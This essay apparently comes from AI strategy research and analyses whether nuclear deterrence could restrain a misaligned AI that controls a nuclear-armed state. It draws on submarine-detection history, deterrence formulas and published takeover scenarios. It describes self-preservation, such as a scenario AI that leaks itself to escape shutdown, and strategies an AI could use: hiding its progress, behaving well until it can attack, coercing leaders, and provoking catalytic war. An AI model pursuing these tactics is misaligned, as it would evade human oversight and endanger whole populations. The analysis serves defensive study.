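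Long and Green also look at mobile missiles. When the Soviet Union deployed a road-mobile intercontinental missile in 1985, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. According to a declassified history from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Planners hoped to find the missiles by intercepting radio messages between the launchers, their support vehicles and headquarters. The evidence of success is patchier here. Censors removed the two pages of the history on the NSA's contribution, and the stealthy drone meant to watch the launchers never entered service because the government cancelled it.

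Andrew Ross, a political scientist who admires Long and Green's study, notes in *Article Review 41* (2015) how often it relies on words such as "likely" and "could have". His warning is fair for the mobile missiles. The submarine evidence is firmer, although an admiral's confidence does not prove that an attack nobody carried out would have worked. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any date. The Soviet Union also had hardened silos and, from the 1960s, could launch missiles from them within minutes, so being able to destroy its submarines did not mean that the United States could disarm it.

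The Soviet Union was rich, secretive and deeply afraid of a first strike, yet its submarines were still trackable for years at a time. This suggests that rivals could not always keep up even when research moved at its ordinary pace. AI could make such periods of vulnerability more frequent.

Experts who lack secret evidence can misjudge whether a country's forces can be found. American officials interviewed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war, and mapped many military sites from their accounts. Yet in the 1950s most strategists at the RAND Corporation believed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases. The air force officers who heard RAND's briefings knew that this was wrong. Present-day writers who say that submarines are safe also lack the secret evidence and could be wrong in the same way, though that evidence might equally show that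 detection is harder than it looks.

### What a rival would and would not notice

The Soviet navy learned from a spy ring that the Americans were tracking its submarines. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) recounts that American leaders had kept the tracking secret because they feared the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. Once the Soviets knew, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Without the spies, the submarines might have stayed exposed for longer.

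The episode supports Winter-Levy's worry about gains that rivals cannot see. Rivals could also misinterpret what they observe. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as satellites for another purpose, such as data centres in space.

Pruet and colleagues note that an advance in data analysis made inside a small data centre may be essentially invisible from outside. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), the most sceptical recent study of submarine detection, finds that AI processing of the sound picked up by passive sonar is the only one of the much-discussed new technologies that can improve detection. Sanchez calls the gains evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. If that is wrong, the error could stay hidden, because the improvement would be in software running on recordings that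 navies already make. Such surprises are limited, though, because software cannot recover a sound that no hydrophone recorded.

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about the chance of retaliation. If the AI in a captured state had secretly learned to track every submarine, outside leaders could keep making threats with complete confidence after those threats had stopped restraining the AI.

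A state cannot coerce its rivals with an ability they don't know about, and they may not believe a claim made without proof. To use its advantage for coercion, the captured state would therefore have to show it, which would give rivals a chance to respond, though it might manage to disclose only part. Green and Long describe how the United States in the 1980s apparently let Moscow learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false details about how. If the state planned a surprise attack instead, it would have to keep the secret and do without realistic practice. James Holmes of the US Naval War College, in *Article Review 145* (2020), warns that a weapon kept wholly secret tends to perform poorly in action because its users have never trained with it properly. An AI planning a first strike, which is the more dangerous case, would have more reason to hide its progress than one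 that hoped to win by intimidation, and its progress would therefore be harder to notice.

### What AI has sped up so far

AI has improved most at software and mathematics. Pimpale says AI is already widely used for programming and mentions new results in mathematics and physics. Progress in programming and mathematics has stayed fast since. These gains apply directly to sonar analysis, satellite imagery, cryptography and cyberattacks, where a rival would also be least likely to notice them. AI companies have begun training their models for electrical engineering and three-dimensional design, but Pimpale still considers current systems weak at reasoning about physical objects.

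There is less evidence on how much AI speeds up laboratory science. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues thought the case for a substantial acceleration was getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of it and no sound way to project it forward. One of their examples is the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI had shown promise in that search but had not produced a confirmed breakthrough. None of this evidence comes close to showing a tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing, and none of it concerns how fast anyone can build submarines, satellites or interceptors.

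Armed forces also need time to adopt new tools. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the OpenAI researchers that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. A captured state might avoid much of that delay.

The size of the lead matters as much as the speed. Pimpale puts the present American lead over China at about seven months, while turning a sufficient lead into the power to disarm would take two to five years. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would have AI as good as the AI the Americans started with while they still had at least seventeen months of work left, and could use it to develop countermeasures. But Pimpale expects leads to grow as AI contributes more to its own development and governments guard their secrets more closely. A seven-month lead would also be a larger advantage if AI progressed faster.

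Russia, which holds the largest arsenal, is in a weaker position. It has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects its military in the 2030s to rely on openly released models several years behind the best. The strongest open models trail by only months today, but companies in other countries, or the captured state itself, would decide whether Russia kept receiving them.

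## The case that the deterrent would survive but not contain the captured state

A captured state might achieve its aims without finding and destroying other states' missile submarines. On this view, those states' nuclear weapons would keep preventing invasion and nuclear attack, while the AI gained power in ways that no government would start a nuclear war to stop. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that even a large AI lead probably wouldn't make a disarming strike safe enough to try, but that nuclear states without their own AI would probably still lose their power eventually. The leading power in the essay is a United States under human control, but a misaligned AI would have the same options and might find some of them easier to use.

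In the inequality *s* × *w* × *C* > *G*, the term *w* is the probability that outside leaders use the weapons they still have. It may be close to one after a nuclear attack on Moscow and close to zero after an unfair trade demand, however many warheads survive. Even open fighting might not raise it much. According to a Hoover Institution study, nuclear threats have prevented direct conventional strikes between Russia and NATO, but a conventional war between nuclear-armed states is still possible as long as each side is determined not to use nuclear weapons first.

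### Demands too small for a war

Salami-slicing means taking something large in steps so small that none is worth fighting over. The essay's example is Taiwan. The United States could build up overwhelming conventional forces a little at a time, while its propaganda convinced the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat. China's nuclear weapons would be untouched, but Beijing would have no obvious moment to threaten to use them.

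Suppose a government would rather fight a nuclear war than lose half of what it values, and the AI takes 3 per cent at a time. After seventeen demands the government has lost 51 per cent, though no single demand came near its limit. A government that foresaw this would refuse the first demand, but a threat of nuclear war over 3 per cent is hard to believe, and the AI would know that.

According to the essay, the main weakness of this strategy is that nobody can tell in advance which demand will provoke a leader to escalate. Leaders make that decision partly for reasons of personal honour, domestic politics and fear for their regime, so one may tolerate a great deal and another may overreact to a minor insult. If each demand carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, the total chance is 16 per cent after seventeen demands and about 40 per cent after fifty. This calculation treats the demands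 as independent, which probably overstates the AI's risk, because it would learn from each response and could stop pushing a leader who seemed close to escalating. But to rely on this, it would have to predict very well how individual people behave under extreme stress.

Nuclear-armed states have historically been hard to coerce, as Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, which is somewhat encouraging for the defender. But the clearest cases, such as North Korea's refusal to give up its weapons programme, involve governments keeping what they consider vital. North Korea also depends on China for coal and food, which gives Beijing influence over it that its warheads don't remove.

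### Sabotage and persuasion

The AI could also weaken its rivals without demanding anything. The essay describes automated attacks on a rival's industry and military research that the attacker could deny. If such attacks cut a country's growth from 10 to 8 per cent a year, its economy would be 31 per cent smaller after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, although the loss in any one year would not be much more than 2 per cent. The attacks would be harder to deny in this scenario, because governments that knew about the AI would suspect it whenever a power station failed. They might then blame it for real accidents, which would make a crisis more likely.

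The AI might instead turn its rivals against each other. Strategists call a war between two nuclear states that a third party deliberately provokes a "catalytic nuclear war". Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, notes that writers have usually assumed the third party would be a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group, and raises the possibility that it could now be an AI. A captured state would have an unusually strong motive to provoke such a war, since fighting between, say, Russia and China would use up warheads that might otherwise deter it. But the captured state would also risk being hit in that war.

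Persuasion is the hardest of these methods to assess. The essay predicts that a superhuman persuader would be very effective against a leader who has no AI help. It tentatively predicts that leaders with AI advisers would hold out, because they would trust their own advisers more and those advisers would be arguing for the truth. The advantage of trust depends on where the advisers come from, since a government that got its AI from the captured state would have no independent way to check the persuader's claims. The advantage of truth seems doubtful, because a skilled persuader can mislead with carefully chosen facts.

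In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview about how an AI takeover might happen, Carl Shulman says he thinks people resist persuasion fairly well. He sees propaganda as one tool among several, not a "magic weapon." An AI that had hacked a government's phones would know its leaders' secrets and movements, so it could back up an argument with a bribe or a believable threat of assassination. Such a threat might work on a president who would not yield to any threat against the country.

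### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Economic growth doesn't break any international rule, so it gives rivals even less reason for war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether growth alone could give the leading AI country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves out military intervention.

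Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size for ever. AI that could do both mental and physical work might end this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more robots and AI systems, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded, and the larger economy would grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

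*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. The table applies the formula to a captured state that begins with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 6 per cent a year, while everyone else together begins at 4 per cent. The starting figures are invented.

| Years | Captured state's output | Everyone else's output | Captured state's share |
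|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The change looks manageable for most of this period and then becomes very fast. In the last row, the captured state's economy is doubling about every six weeks. The formula gives infinite output shortly afterwards, so it must break down at some point, but Davidson finds doubling times of weeks plausible at the limit of technology. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

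To outgrow the rest of the world, the captured state must start with more than half of world output, because countries that trade with each other grow like a single economy, and the larger bloc pulls ahead. The United States has about a quarter now. Davidson thinks an AI lead could take it to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. (A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would make the American share 73 per cent.) The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also uses the Industrial Revolution as a comparison, because the countries that industrialised then pulled away from the rest. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, but an AI takeover that other governments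 knew about would presumably drive many of those allies away.

Davidson's strongest objection to his own argument is that the leader has to invent each technology, while other countries can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it. Businesses in the leading country would also want to sell AI services to foreign factories, so much of the new machinery would end up abroad. He concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread of its technology and machinery, and that the United States today would struggle to do this. A small group that seized power and ran the economy through obedient AIs might manage it. A misaligned AI in charge of a great power would be in much the same position, since it wouldn't need to win over exporters or voters. It would also be harder to spy on. A comment on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's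 essay argues that leaks would fall sharply once AIs did all the sensitive research, because no human would know anything worth stealing.

The AI would still need foreign parts. No country can make advanced chips alone, and in one of Davidson's examples a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. Outside states could therefore do real damage with an embargo in the early years, before the captured state could make everything itself.

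It is less obvious how wealth would overcome a nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat, partly under the economic strain of the arms race. This is good evidence that warheads cannot hold a state together. However, the arsenal outlived the state, and Russia has since used it to deter much richer countries. North Korea is poorer still and has not collapsed. A very large economy would more likely matter because it could pay for sensors and interceptors that are too expensive today, in which case the deterrent would eventually fail.

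Davidson also argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent, without crossing anyone's border, by taking control of the sun's energy in space. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take nearly all of the rest, or only about 60 per cent.

### The captured arsenal as a shield

Outside states might want to bomb the data centres of a country that was growing like this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten cyberattacks or physical strikes against any state that races towards superintelligence. But an AI that controlled the United States could threaten any attacker with 1,770 deployed warheads, and outside leaders would care about their own cities even if the AI cared little about American ones.

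In Shulman's takeover scenario, an AI starts without nuclear weapons and has to develop a pathogen capable of killing most people before it can bargain with governments as a superpower would. After that, anyone planning to destroy its servers would have to consider that most of their own citizens would probably die. A captured nuclear state would have this kind of leverage from the start.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that governments would surely accept enormous losses to avoid losing everything to the AI. Shulman replied that the choice would not look so clear to them, because they would be comparing certain death now with promises of good treatment that might be true and some hope of catching up later. Shulman thinks a threat of mass destruction could hold off interference while the AI built infrastructure that no longer needed people, though he does not think the threat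 is enough to take over the world.

The AI could also reduce pressure from rivals by offering concessions. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, rivals discover that a nuclear state is close to overwhelming superiority. The state offers them token concessions, they underestimate the danger, and it uses the extra months to achieve that superiority. As a precedent, the essay cites the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, for which it counts two years between a defector's revelations and the first foreign inspections. A delay of months matters a great deal if the state's economy doubles in weeks. The essay also describes the opposite outcome, in which the other nuclear states make serious threats and the leading state agrees to a joint project that removes its advantage.

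The captured state's own nuclear weapons would protect it only partly. According to the LessWrong comment, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Nuclear weapons are much better at deterring an attack than an embargo. If the captured state threatened nuclear war unless other countries sold it chips, the threat would be about as hard to believe as a threat by those countries to start one over a small demand. Outside states could also copy the AI's own tactics by launching cyberattacks that slow its research but don't justify a nuclear reply, although an AI well ahead of them would probably be good at stopping these.

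### Deals with governments and with other AIs

All of this assumes that outside states don't cooperate with the AI. Shulman describes an AI that approaches countries behind in the technology, such as Russia or North Korea, and offers them advanced technology in return for workers, server farms and sites for building robots. Their governments would have good reason to distrust the AI, but it could hand over something useful at once as proof, and each government would worry that a rival would accept if it refused. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept, and Shulman agreed that one might hope so.

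Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were local people with grievances against them, and the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies as well. This use of the comparison is better than the usual one about superior weapons because it applies whether or not the weaker side can strike back. Shulman adds that the AI could quickly improve its partners' weapons and targeting, soon making them too dangerous to attack.

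A deal with Russia could change the nuclear balance more than years of work on missile defence. If Russia sided with a captured United States, or promised to stay out of any conflict, the usable warheads facing the AI would fall from 6,045 to 1,645.

The AI might also make a deal with other AIs. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every major military to come to depend on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, Cotra thinks they might cooperate against both governments even if they wanted different things. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, describes such a deal. The two countries' superintelligent systems negotiate what looks like a peace agreement but is actually a bargain between the AIs. The resulting system inherits goals from both and later kills almost everyone.

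A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes the bargaining in more detail. An American system called Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese system, which is also misaligned, could keep the copy locked up but decides to cooperate. To prevent either from cheating, the two combine hundreds of thousands of their running copies into one interdependent organisation. When the US government does shut Agent-4 down, Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that it refused to be Washington's tool for world domination, and that with its help they could stand up to the United States. Most have no comparable AI of their own, so they would lose more than China by refusing.

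These stories show only that such deals are conceivable. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the bargain in the earlier scenario implausible because one AI is much stronger than the other and negotiation is difficult. The stronger AI has less reason to share, and the weaker one has little protection if the stronger later breaks its word. Merging copies is one answer to this problem, but it requires each AI to understand the other's goals well enough to trust the result. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that a rogue AI could seize military power from governments. Even if one had done so in the captured state, the same doubt would apply to each further country whose AI had to turn against its leaders.

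### Who could use the time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear deterrence mainly gives states time. Its verdict differs for each group of states, depending on what the group could do with that time.

An American AI lead would probably not defeat China's deterrent. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and develop new weapons of mass destruction. Even if it lagged behind the United States, China would only have to keep Washington too unsure of success to attack. It could use the time this gained to make its forces harder to destroy, which would gain it more time.

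Russia has a far larger and more varied arsenal but could barely compete in AI, so the author expects its economy and conventional forces to become obsolete. Its only real source of influence would then be nuclear weapons, which are of little use in anything short of a catastrophe. The smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overpower because they have fewer warheads for defences to stop and depend more on trade and on larger countries. These states vary widely, though. France, with its independent arsenal, is in a stronger position than North Korea, or than Britain, which a captured United States could pressure simply by refusing to maintain British missiles.

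These conclusions depend on which state the AI captures. If it captured China, the United States would be among the outsiders and could use the time at least as well as China could in the essay. If it captured Russia, the AI would probably need the time more than its opponents did.

The author concedes that Russia's prospects would improve if another country, such as China, supplied it with computer chips and advanced models. Governments rarely give a rival their best technology, but a captured United States would give China a strong reason to do so, because Russia's warheads would make up most of the nuclear force facing the AI. Such help would also make it harder for the AI to win Russia over with an offer of its own.

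Time helps the outside states only if they can build AI that they control. They would have to do so in a hurry, against an opponent that might be growing faster. Cotra expects developers everywhere to train military AI systems in broadly similar ways, so if nobody understood how the first great power had lost control of its AI, a programme in Beijing or Washington could end the same way.

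## The case that a misaligned AI would not be deterred by threats to people

Nuclear threats deter governments partly because governments want their people to live. A misaligned AI might not share that wish, and it might also recover from its losses much more easily. A commenter under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that a state can spread its AI infrastructure over many sites and, after a war, restore destroyed AI systems from backups or surviving copies. According to the comment, an AI could therefore accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if it destroyed all of the enemy's, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild without opposition.

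The essay's author replied that a state's values determine how large a lead it needs before it will attack. A democratic United States would not try to overpower China unless it was almost certain to avoid catastrophic retaliation. A ruler that cares mainly about the distant future, tolerates risk or can rebuild easily would accept worse odds. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes between a "decisive" advantage, which makes success almost certain, and an "overwhelming" one, which also keeps the attacker's losses close to zero. Most governments would presumably want an overwhelming advantage before attacking a nuclear state, while an AI that could easily replace what it lost might accept a decisive one.

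Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) also warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

### The odds an attacker would accept

In the inequality *s* × *w* × *C* > *G*, the product *s* × *w* is the chance that retaliation arrives. It is simpler here to call that chance 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that no retaliation arrives, and to write *D* for the loss the attacker assigns to retaliation. The threat then deters an attack if

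(1 − *q*) × *D* > *G*

Suppose the attacker gains *G* = 1 whether or not anyone retaliates. A government with *D* = 100, which thinks retaliation is a hundred times as bad as the gain is good, holds back until *q* reaches 99 per cent. An AI with *D* = 2 holds back only until *q* reaches 50 per cent, and one with *D* below 1 attacks even when retaliation is certain.

If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten of a state's submarines, and the state had no other weapons that could retaliate, the government in this example would find the attack far too dangerous, but the AI would go ahead.

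The assumption that the attacker always keeps its gain may be too generous. In the nuclear standoff that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes, the attacker gains only if its first strike succeeds. The threat then works if (1 − *q*) × *D* > *q* × *G*, ignoring the fixed cost of the attack. The table compares the two assumptions, with *G* = 1.

| Loss from retaliation (*D*) | Attacks once *q* reaches, if it keeps the gain either way | Attacks once *q* reaches, if it gains only when no retaliation arrives |
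|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | Attacks at any *q* | 33% |

The choice matters a great deal for an AI that does not dread retaliation, though it hardly matters for a government that does. The comment's scenario, in which the AI suffers terrible damage but has the world to itself afterwards, assumes that the AI keeps its gain.

That is easier to imagine in a war between two states than in this scenario. Suppose a captured United States destroyed Russia and lost 99 per cent of its own industry to retaliation. China, India, France and Britain would remain, as would many countries without nuclear weapons but with undamaged factories and armies. They would know what the AI had done and would probably search for the surviving 1 per cent. The AI would have to destroy them all, win them over, or rebuild in secret. Several independent opponents therefore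 provide some protection even against an AI that is indifferent to its own population.

### What the AI needs from its cities

An AI can survive as a file, but it needs working computers to do anything. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The AI could bury thousands of copies, but none could run without electricity and many chips. At present people run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and staff the chip plants, and many of them live in cities that a retaliatory strike would destroy. So even an AI that placed no value on these people would have a practical reason to avoid a countervalue strike.

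This reason would weaken as robots took over the work. If the surviving 1 per cent worked like a small copy of the old economy, it would have to grow a hundredfold to recover, or double between six and seven times. That would take about 134 years at 3.5 per cent growth a year, but only about 40 weeks if output doubled every six weeks, as the captured state's does at the end of the growth example based on Davidson's formula.

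But in that formula an economy grows faster because it is larger, so a strike that shrank it would also slow its growth. Losing 99 per cent of its output at the end of the example would put the captured state back where it had started sixteen and a half years earlier. If the rest of the world were undamaged, the captured state's share of world output would fall from 98 per cent to about a third. It would probably recover faster than it had first grown, because the backups would preserve its knowledge. Even so, a delay of several years would give its opponents a good chance to destroy what was left of it.

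The surviving 1 per cent is also unlikely to include every kind of facility the AI needs. An AI could keep 1 per cent of its mines, roads and power stations and have no chip plant. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, an online essay that models attacks on AI infrastructure, estimates that no more than about ten plants worldwide make or package the most advanced chips. Destroying them would probably eliminate more than 90 per cent of the future supply of compute for years.

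The author is less optimistic about attacks on data centres. Even a state that lost 90 per cent of its compute would soon make up much of the loss, because on current trends each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's. It could also give most of its surviving chips to its leading AI project. The author estimates that attacks on compute would typically delay AI development by one to five years.

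This probably understates the effect of nuclear retaliation, because the model assumes that the damaged state keeps building data centres as planned, which it could not do after losing its cities and power grid.

The AI would depend on people until it had automated the last essential industry. If robots ran nine factories out of ten but the tenth made a part that all the others needed, killing the workers in the tenth could still stop the other nine. An AI that understood this would automate that factory, stockpile parts, and move its power stations and data centres away from likely targets before it risked a war. Other governments could watch for these preparations, which are easier to see than improvements in software. But an AI's good behaviour in the meantime would not prove that deterrence works, because an AI that planned to attack later would have the same reason to behave well.

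Human rulers could face a similar temptation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the concern that leaders could gamble with civilian lives more easily once they have secured themselves and their state no longer needs civilians for industry. It considers riskier bargaining and attempts to seize resources more likely results than deliberate nuclear war. An AI in the same position might also prefer these to a first strike.

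### Reasons for caution that do not depend on people

Even a fully automated AI would have something to lose, because it would already run a great power. Suppose it controls a quarter of the world's resources, and a war would leave it with either everything or nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 25 per cent. If its satisfaction instead rises with the square root of what it holds, each gain matters less than the one before. A quarter of the world then gives it half the satisfaction of holding everything, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent.

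Modest goals would also help, because they make *G* smaller. If *G* is 0.1 and *D* is still 2, the AI holds back until *q* reaches 95 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when *G* is 1. But an AI with a modest goal may still want a great deal of power to protect that goal. For example, an AI that wanted only to finish one project might see any government able to shut it down as an obstacle.

An AI might postpone an attack and still carry it out later. Suppose *G* is 1, *D* is 1.5, and the chance of escaping retaliation is 50 per cent now but will be 95 per cent in five years. An attack now is worth 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 to the AI, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it. An attack in five years is worth 1 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.925, so a patient AI should wait. Now suppose it also has a 25 per cent chance each year of losing power, perhaps because another country is building a stronger AI.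 The value of waiting falls to about 0.22, so the AI should attack immediately. Pressure that threatens an AI's hold on power could therefore lead it to attack sooner.

Nobody knows which of these attitudes a misaligned AI would have, and the behaviour of current models in simulated crises is only weak evidence. An AI that could always use more resources, for example to run more copies of itself, might value resources nearly in proportion to their quantity. An AI trained largely on human writing might pick up some human caution. A misaligned AI might also care about people to some degree, and even slight concern would lead it to assign a higher *D* to the loss of a city.

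### Threatening what the opponent values

American planners faced a milder version of this problem during the Cold War. They doubted that threatening Soviet cities was the best way to deter Soviet leaders, who might care more about their own power than about the population. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which set out the targeting policy for the "countervailing strategy". The directive emphasised Soviet military forces, the leadership and its command system, and the industries that supported the war effort. It aimed to convince Soviet leaders that no nuclear war could end in what they would consider a victory. Many of these targets were in or near cities, so attacking them would still have killed millions of people.

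Mao Zedong's record offers some support for this approach. In 1957 Mao told other communist leaders that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. But in 1969, after the Soviet Union hinted at a nuclear attack, Mao's government moved senior leaders out of Beijing and agreed to talks about the disputed border. The 1957 remark may have been bluster, but Mao acted cautiously when his government itself was in danger.

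The equivalent targets for an AI would be data centres, chip plants and the power grid. One of the more extreme measures on Delaney's list of ways to disrupt a rival's AI is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the rival's territory. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and power lines over a very wide area, and Delaney writes that a small number of detonations might set AI development back by years. A few surviving missiles could therefore be enough, even if the state firing them did not know where every data centre was. But a long blackout would also kill many people by cutting off water, food and medical care, and an AI with time to prepare could shield its most important equipment.

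Some of the most frightening threats would work less well on an AI than on people. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions engineered diseases and "salted" bombs, which spread unusually harmful fallout, as last resorts for a state whose missiles no longer deter. An AI would fear them only while it still needed human workers. The same is mostly true of nuclear winter, which Goldstein and Salib suggest a weaker state could threaten to cause, though dimmer sunlight would also cut the output of the AI's solar panels. If *D* is below 1, even certain retaliation of this kind would not deter the AI.

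Outside states might do better by tying a specific loss to each act of aggression. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists" for military actions, and suggests matching each human city with a cluster of computers. For instance, France could announce which data centres it would destroy if the AI destroyed Lyon. Choosing a matching loss would be hard, because France would value Lyon far more than the AI valued any one data centre, and the AI would have a strong incentive to understate its losses.

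The AI would also decide where to put its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities so that attacks on them would kill fewer people. A captured state might instead put its computers among apartment blocks and hospitals, hoping that outside leaders would hesitate to strike. But an attack on its cities would then also destroy the computers, which it valued most, so threats to cities would again deter it to some extent. A hidden reserve of computers would be a better defence, since outside states can only credibly threaten what they can find.

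### Threats to AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence based on threats to AI projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would sabotage a project because it looked dangerous, without waiting for an attack. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

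The most important warning sign they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Delaney is less sure that the threats would work, and gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out serious sabotage if it expects this, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down if that sabotage happens. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that this form of deterrence delays superintelligence by at least six months.

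If an AI already ran a great power, the scheme would at least threaten the right things, but it would come too late for its original purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja want the scheme to hold back dangerous AI development for some years while states set up something more stable. Destroying data centres could weaken an AI already in power, but copies of it would survive. In *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, attacks launched in the last year before superintelligence delay its arrival by three years at most. The AI could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who attacked its data centres.

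Threats might also fail because the AI would gain little by complying. Critics at RAND objected that a country that halts its AI project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined state towards less risky research and force it to spend resources on protecting its data centres. This answer does not help if outside states demand that an AI give up power or shut down, because the AI might consider obeying as bad as any punishment.

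To deter the AI, outside states would have to leave it something worth keeping. They could threaten to strike its data centres if it invaded another country or exceeded an agreed limit on compute, and promise to leave them alone otherwise. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, recommends that AI strategists draw on Cold War ideas such as flexible targeting. But outside states would also need to know whether the AI was complying, and the paper warns against assuming that great powers will be able to see how far their rivals' AI has advanced. An AI in charge of a state would be particularly difficult to inspect.

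The scheme could even make an AI takeover more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the most effective way to deter a rival may be to direct one's best AI systems against it. Developers would then have an incentive to build systems that seek power over human opponents, a dangerous trait if those systems are misaligned.

### Bargaining with an AI

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some agreement both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein applies this idea, which political scientists call the bargaining model of war, to conflict between humans and AI. Suppose the two sides are competing for a pot worth 1, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both should prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 0.4.

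If the AI did not mind the destruction at all, war would be worth 0.5 to it and still only 0.4 to the humans. A deal that gave the AI between 0.5 and 0.6 would be better for both than war. Peace would therefore still be possible, but the AI could demand more because it would lose less in a war.

Deals fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If each believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would want at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is more than half of a pot worth 1. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AI. Tests of AI systems are a poor guide to how they would perform in a war, there has never been an AI-human war to learn from, and people may assume that a machine could not beat them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a government could enter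 a confrontation without realising that it had already been compromised by cyberattacks. The AI would then know that the government's confidence in its nuclear weapons was mistaken.

Deals can also fail because one side is getting stronger. If the AI's chance of winning is likely to rise, human governments cannot count on it to respect today's terms later. That gives them a reason to fight early, which in turn gives the AI a reason to strike first. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in AI ability especially dangerous, because gradual concessions cannot keep up with them. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power, such as letting the AI improve itself a little, which would strengthen it, or installing an off-switch, which would weaken it. This is a serious problem for outside states trying to reassure a captured state, since their promise to leave its data centres alone would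 get harder to keep as the AI's economy grew.

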